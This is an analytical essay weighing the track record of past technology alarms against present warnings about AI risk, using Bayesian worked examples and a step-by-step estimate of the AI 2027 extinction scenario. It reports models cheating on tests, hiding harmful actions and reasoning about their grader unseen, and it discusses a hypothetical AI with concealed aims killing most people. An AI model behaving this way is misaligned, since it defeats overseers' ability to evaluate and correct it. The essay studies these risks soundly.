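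Most of these findings also fit the moderate view that AI will cause serious accidents but people can contain them. A moderate would predict cheating, hidden failures and some harmful actions, but would expect engineers to find and fix them, as they did with earlier machines. The findings are stronger evidence against Samuel's confidence than against the moderate view. Moderates disagree with people who warn of losing control of AI mainly about whether a model will pursue its own aims for months, hide this from its supervisors, and gain enough power that they can't stop it.

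Better tests of the argument for extinction are possible within a few years, as companies give models longer projects and more authority. If models become able to run research programmes or businesses for months, and harmful actions become rarer in real use as well as in tests the models recognize, an important prediction of the argument will have failed. If the models become better at hiding harmful actions, investigators will need evidence from inside the models to tell whether such actions are rarer or just better hidden. Højmark and colleagues describe early work of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was thinking about its grader in around 5% of sampled training runs, including some where it had written nothing about grading.

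## How much weight the record gives to present warnings about AI

People who agree about what AI models have done so far still disagree about how worried to be, partly because they draw different lessons from history. Some point to all the earlier warnings that turned out to be wrong, while others note that many of the people now giving warnings were right about how fast AI would improve.

### Four answers

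John Mueller, who thinks people overstated the risk of nuclear war, believes alarms should carry much less weight because they have so often been wrong. In September 2026 he added AI to a long list of failed prophecies. Soon after the Second World War, H. G. Wells said that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand", and the American diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". Later alarms were about Japan, China and terrorism. Mueller thinks people who now give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity are just being more careful, since if everyone survives they can say they were "90 percent right". Most of his examples are about war and rivalry between countries, though, so they are more useful for judging predictions about governments than about machines.

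James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, goes further. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and nuclear weapons the only technology that has ever posed an existential risk. One prediction he cites as a failure, from 2019, was that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. Lewis says Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million extra deaths by the end of 2021, so the prediction was much closer than he suggests.

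Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, calls such episodes technopanics. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the term to AI and defines it as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. By that definition, a technopanic could be justified. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer favors letting people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using narrow laws against particular abuses.

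The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman thinks the record supports the opposite conclusion. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he imagines two groups of experts, one that sounds reasonable but keeps being wrong and another that sounds insane but keeps being right. He puts Ed Zitron in the first group and Daniel Kokotajlo in the second. Kokotajlo predicted in 2021, when he had "no job in the industry and nothing to sell", that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. The groups look so different partly because Bregman chose their members. Including Elon Musk's failed forecasts and Gary Marcus's correct ones for 2025 would make the contrast much weaker.

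Others think long-range forecasts are too unreliable to act on, whoever makes them. Holden Karnofsky had argued that people who study the distant future today are more careful than the old futurists, because they state probabilities and spend thousands of hours on their reports. Luu replied that today's forecasters had added probabilities to the same weak methods. For example, Karnofsky had relied on Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report to estimate the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The estimate depended mostly on how much cheaper computing would become. The chance was 34% if computers stopped improving and 88% if computing became free and unlimited. Luu objected that someone without deep knowledge of chips had made up the crucial number, and said a plain guess would at least be honest. Luu had written in 2015 that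 people underestimated AI's ability to take over jobs, so the objection does not reflect a general doubt about AI.

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* bases advice to governments on this kind of doubt, calling forecasts beyond about five years almost useless for policy. But poor forecasting is not a reason for calm, because it makes predictions of safety decades ahead unreliable too. Forecasts can also make powerful AI look further away than it is, as Cotra's did by misjudging how fast AI methods would improve.

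The remaining answer is that the record matters less than the argument itself. Ben Landau-Taylor, who wrote the history of failed apocalypses in Palladium, comes close to this view. He thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he rejects the case for imminent doom from AI mainly because he sees gaps in it. This is the best approach for anyone able to judge the argument, but most people can't. Simon Newcomb's case against flying machines, for example, would have looked sound to nearly all of his readers, so it helps to know how often convincing arguments have been wrong.

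### From a record to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how to combine past cases with a new warning. In its odds form, it is

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, and the likelihood ratio compares how common warnings are for dangerous and for harmless technologies.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that experts warn about 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. A dangerous technology is then four times as likely to draw a warning as a harmless one. Out of 1,000 technologies, experts would warn about 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 230 warnings would be correct, so a warning raises the probability of serious danger from 5% to about 17%.

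| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts warn | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Experts do not warn | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In this invented world, 190 of the 230 warnings are false alarms. A warning still more than triples the chance that a technology is dangerous, and the absence of one lowers it to 10 in 770, or 1.3%. Someone reading old newspapers might miss this and decide that experts' warnings were worthless, because they would find almost five mistaken warnings for every sound one. So even if Mueller is right that most alarms have been false, it could still be a mistake to ignore the next one.

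The next table shows the probability after a warning for other starting points and ratios.

| Probability before the warning | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

In these terms, Mueller and Lewis think the ratio for popular alarm is close to 1. Bregman thinks it is high for warnings from people who have been right before. Luu's criticism suggests that any number put into the formula would be a guess. People who prefer to judge the argument itself are using different evidence, which has its own ratio.

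Nobody has measured the ratio for expert warnings. Neither Mazur's set of 31 controversies nor the set of 88 alleged overreactions that Hansen's team sorted has data for the second row of the first table.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that one more historical example adds little evidence. Suppose two evenly matched countries are at war, and someone searches a hundred aspects of their armies for signs that one particular country will win. Learning that this country has better tanks tells you almost nothing, because a determined searcher would always have found something. Likewise, anyone looking for a foolish old fear will find one. Alexander admits that his own side does the same when it cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" to show that experts can wrongly call things impossible.

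### Which past cases to count

The starting probability that AI will prove dangerous depends on the reference class, the set of past cases with which someone compares AI. If the class contains all new technologies, the probability is very low, because most inventions are harmless, like zips and ballpoint pens. Even then, people have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but few people would call the car a disaster.

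In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They reject treating AI like a separate species, though they don't expect its effects to be small. Their comparison depends on a prediction about AI, because many people who fear it expect it to make plans, which electricity does not do.

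A narrower class contains only technologies whose own builders warned about them. The atomic scientists' warning of an arms race proved right, the biologists' warning about recombinant DNA proved false, and Drexler's warning about nanomachines remains untested. One real danger in two settled cases is too little evidence to support a probability. An estimate that starts from this class also already accounts for the builders' warnings, so they shouldn't be counted again as new evidence. For example, starting at 50% and multiplying the odds by 4 because AI's builders are worried would wrongly raise the estimate to 80%.

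If AI is classed with weapons, the probability that it will kill people is very high, since nearly every weapon that armies have adopted has done so. But companies don't build chatbots to kill, so putting AI in this class assumes that somebody will use it as a weapon or that it will act like an enemy, which is the point in dispute.

For human extinction, the count is zero in every class. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* concludes that estimates should start from zero. This can't be right if it means exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero, so no evidence could ever raise the estimate. A run of cases without a disaster rules out only high risks, as with years without nuclear war. The economist Richard Lipsey and two colleagues listed 24 technologies that transformed whole economies. If each had carried a 12% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving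 all of them would have been 0.88²⁴, or about 5%. The list is therefore good evidence against risks above 12% per technology, but weak evidence against a risk of 1 or 2%.

Someone unsure which class fits can take a weighted average. Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that there is a 90% chance that AI belongs with technologies that have a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance that it belongs with ones that have a 20% risk. The overall risk is

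0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%

Nearly all of this comes from the less likely class, so the result depends on how seriously one takes the reasons for thinking AI is unlike earlier technologies. Counting earlier technologies can't settle that.

Better data would help. Nobody seems to have compiled a dataset that starts with a list of technologies and records who warned about each one, whether they were building it, what reasons they gave and what happened. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes would also need to judge the reasons. Until such a dataset exists, people on both sides will keep choosing examples that support their view.

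### From progress to danger

Bregman's argument works only if people who were right about AI's progress are also likely to be right about its dangers. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) explains why they might not be. The people he affectionately calls crazy believe that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams thinks the evidence supports the direction of each prediction, but he doubts the speed and scale. He also says that none of the arguments for doubt are conclusive, so sceptics have to allow that the people making these predictions may be right.

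The most direct test comes from the XPT. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on the questions that have resolved with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. The accuracy scores so far provide almost no evidence about which group's estimate is closer to the truth.

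This counts only moderately against Bregman, because most of the resolved questions were not about AI, and the experts, who were the more worried group, did better on the AI benchmarks. A correlation near zero also means that a good short-range record doesn't make a low estimate of risk more believable.

Wise's comparison and Hinton's forecast about radiologists both suggest that skill at predicting a technology carries over only partly to predicting its effects. Kokotajlo's record fits this pattern. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* marks 19 of his 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as totally correct, but the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer were right about both the chemical and the harm because one reaction connected them, whereas there is no such direct connection between an AI's high test score and a disaster.

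People have argued most about the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel responded that June with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has studied the subject for a long time, but he didn't try to show that Yudkowsky was wrong about AI.

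Garfinkel cites Yudkowsky's failed forecasts about nanotechnology and his own team's AI, as well as his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement using some deep insights and little computing power to write an AI that could reprogram itself and soon surpass everyone. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more, and they have. But he also praised a project to type common knowledge into a computer by hand, which looks like a dead end. The debate has become less one-sided since 2022. METR's finding that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic makes the self-improvement part of Yudkowsky's picture more plausible, though the speed-up is happening in enormous data centres rather than a basement.

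Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. In a later comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he conceded he had not properly supported his main conclusion and should have explained how he found the examples. He still thought they showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously is not always the best judge of it, because pioneers can become attached to their theories and some people are early because they are overconfident.

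The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Many others have cleaner records because they never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought people could correct for this and still follow the general direction of his views. Even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were double what they should be, Ngo said, that would rarely change which projects deserved funding.

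Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought the difference was far larger than a factor of two. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. If the chance is that high, work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases matters in only one case in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. If the chance is 50%, the same work matters in half of all cases, so it is 5,000 times as valuable.

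Ngo has the better argument about which ideas to investigate, and Shah and Garfinkel have the better argument about how many resources to devote to each danger. Yudkowsky deserves credit for studying machines with unintended aims long before there were models to test, but that early work provides very little support for his near-certainty about how such machines will behave.

### Motives, shared sources and the cost of a mistake

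Many people dismiss warnings about AI because of who gives them. *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026) says that everyone telling the extinction story is selling something. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) argues that someone from the industry predicts doom whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention brings investment. But Messer himself co-founded an AI company, and the investment firm a16z (Andreessen Horowitz), which calls the fear of AI one more moral panic, also makes money from AI companies.

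The weight a warning deserves depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if it were false. If a company would warn of extinction for publicity whether or not the danger was real, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should neither raise nor lower the probability we assign to the danger. Nolan, in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, says Anthropic stole his book to train its models, but he treats this as separate from what people should reasonably fear. A warning deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

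The number of people giving a warning can mislead too. Suppose the probability of danger starts at 5% and ten experts give warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their views independently, the combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability rises to 98%. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, the combined ratio is still 2 and the probability rises only to 10%.

Real groups fall somewhere in between. The effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, had moved towards Yudkowsky's views. Ngo thought this was strong evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, but many of the movement's members had read him. Garfinkel noticed that Yudkowsky's essay about dying with dignity caused a great stir even though it contained hardly any new arguments. Sceptics also share sources. a16z's essay, like many others, draws on the Pessimists Archive.

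People also have to decide what to do before they know who is right. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability of harm > cost of the precaution / (size of the harm × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a programme of safety tests costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $2 trillion disaster. It is worth doing if the chance is above 1%, so people who put it at 5% and 17% should both support it. If the programme cost $200 billion, the threshold would be 20% and both should oppose it. Their disagreement matters only when the threshold falls between their estimates, as it would at $100 billion, where it is 10%. The formula becomes unreliable for extinction, because an almost unlimited harm brings the threshold close to zero, which could justify nearly anything. Alexander notes that nobody has a good theory of where to stop.

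False alarms do harm. Lewis worries that exaggerated fear will lead to laws that stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. Garfinkel worries about the effect on people who believe they will die soon. Thierer's rule avoids much of this harm, and it works well if people can undo a technology's damage once they see it. But leaded petrol would have passed his test in 1925, because the danger to the public was neither concrete nor immediate, and the United States took another 48 years to act.

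Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, finds it ludicrous that Bregman warns of catastrophe and then asks people to call their representatives, protest and donate to safety groups. These responses would be feeble if death were certain, but they are quite sensible if the risk is a few per cent. The advice to panic does not suit a risk of that size.

### Weighing one forecast

The most frightening forecast that Bregman retells, from Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*, is a test case for these ideas. In it, AI releases biological weapons in major cities in 2030, and most of humanity dies within hours.

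*AI 2027* has two endings, one with mass death in 2030 and one in which people survive. Its authors' median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2032, so they took mass death in 2030 seriously as a possibility but did not present it as the expected date. Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, without saying when.

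The next task is to divide the forecast into steps that must all happen for it to come true. The probabilities in the table are rough judgements made for this example, and each is the chance that a step happens if all the steps above it have happened.

| Step, by the end of 2030 | Evidence by December 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | AI is speeding up research; forecasters disagree about 2027 | 40% | 90% |
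| It becomes far more capable than people, including in biology | Shown in mathematics, not in most fields | 20% | 70% |
| It has lasting aims that conflict with people's, and hides them | Cheating and hidden bad work, but no good evidence of lasting aims | 5% | 50% |
| Nobody stops it, and it kills most people | None | 5% | 40% |

The low figures multiply to 0.02% and the high ones to about 13%. The two steps about progress contribute a factor of about 8 to this gap, and the two about danger contribute a factor of 80.

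Kokotajlo's record bears on the first two rows, as does other evidence of rapid progress. For example, Bregman reports that AI led 1% of Anthropic's own AI research tasks in March 2026 and 26% in August. Someone who trusts Kokotajlo completely about progress could use the high figures in those rows and still use the low ones for danger. The result would be about 0.16%, which is eight times the lowest estimate but far below 13%. His co-authors' agreement adds little, since they worked out the scenario together.

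Even the lowest estimate, a 0.02% chance that more than four billion people die, amounts to at least 800,000 expected deaths. That would justify a good deal of testing and monitoring, but not giving up a pension.

It helps to write down in advance what would change the estimate. If no company has handed its AI research over to AI by the end of 2028, the first probability should fall. If investigators learn to identify models' aims by examining their internals, and find no hidden aims in models that have run projects for months, the third should fall a lot. If they find that a model has been secretly pursuing its own plan throughout such a project, the estimate should rise far more than it would if AI proved another famous theorem.
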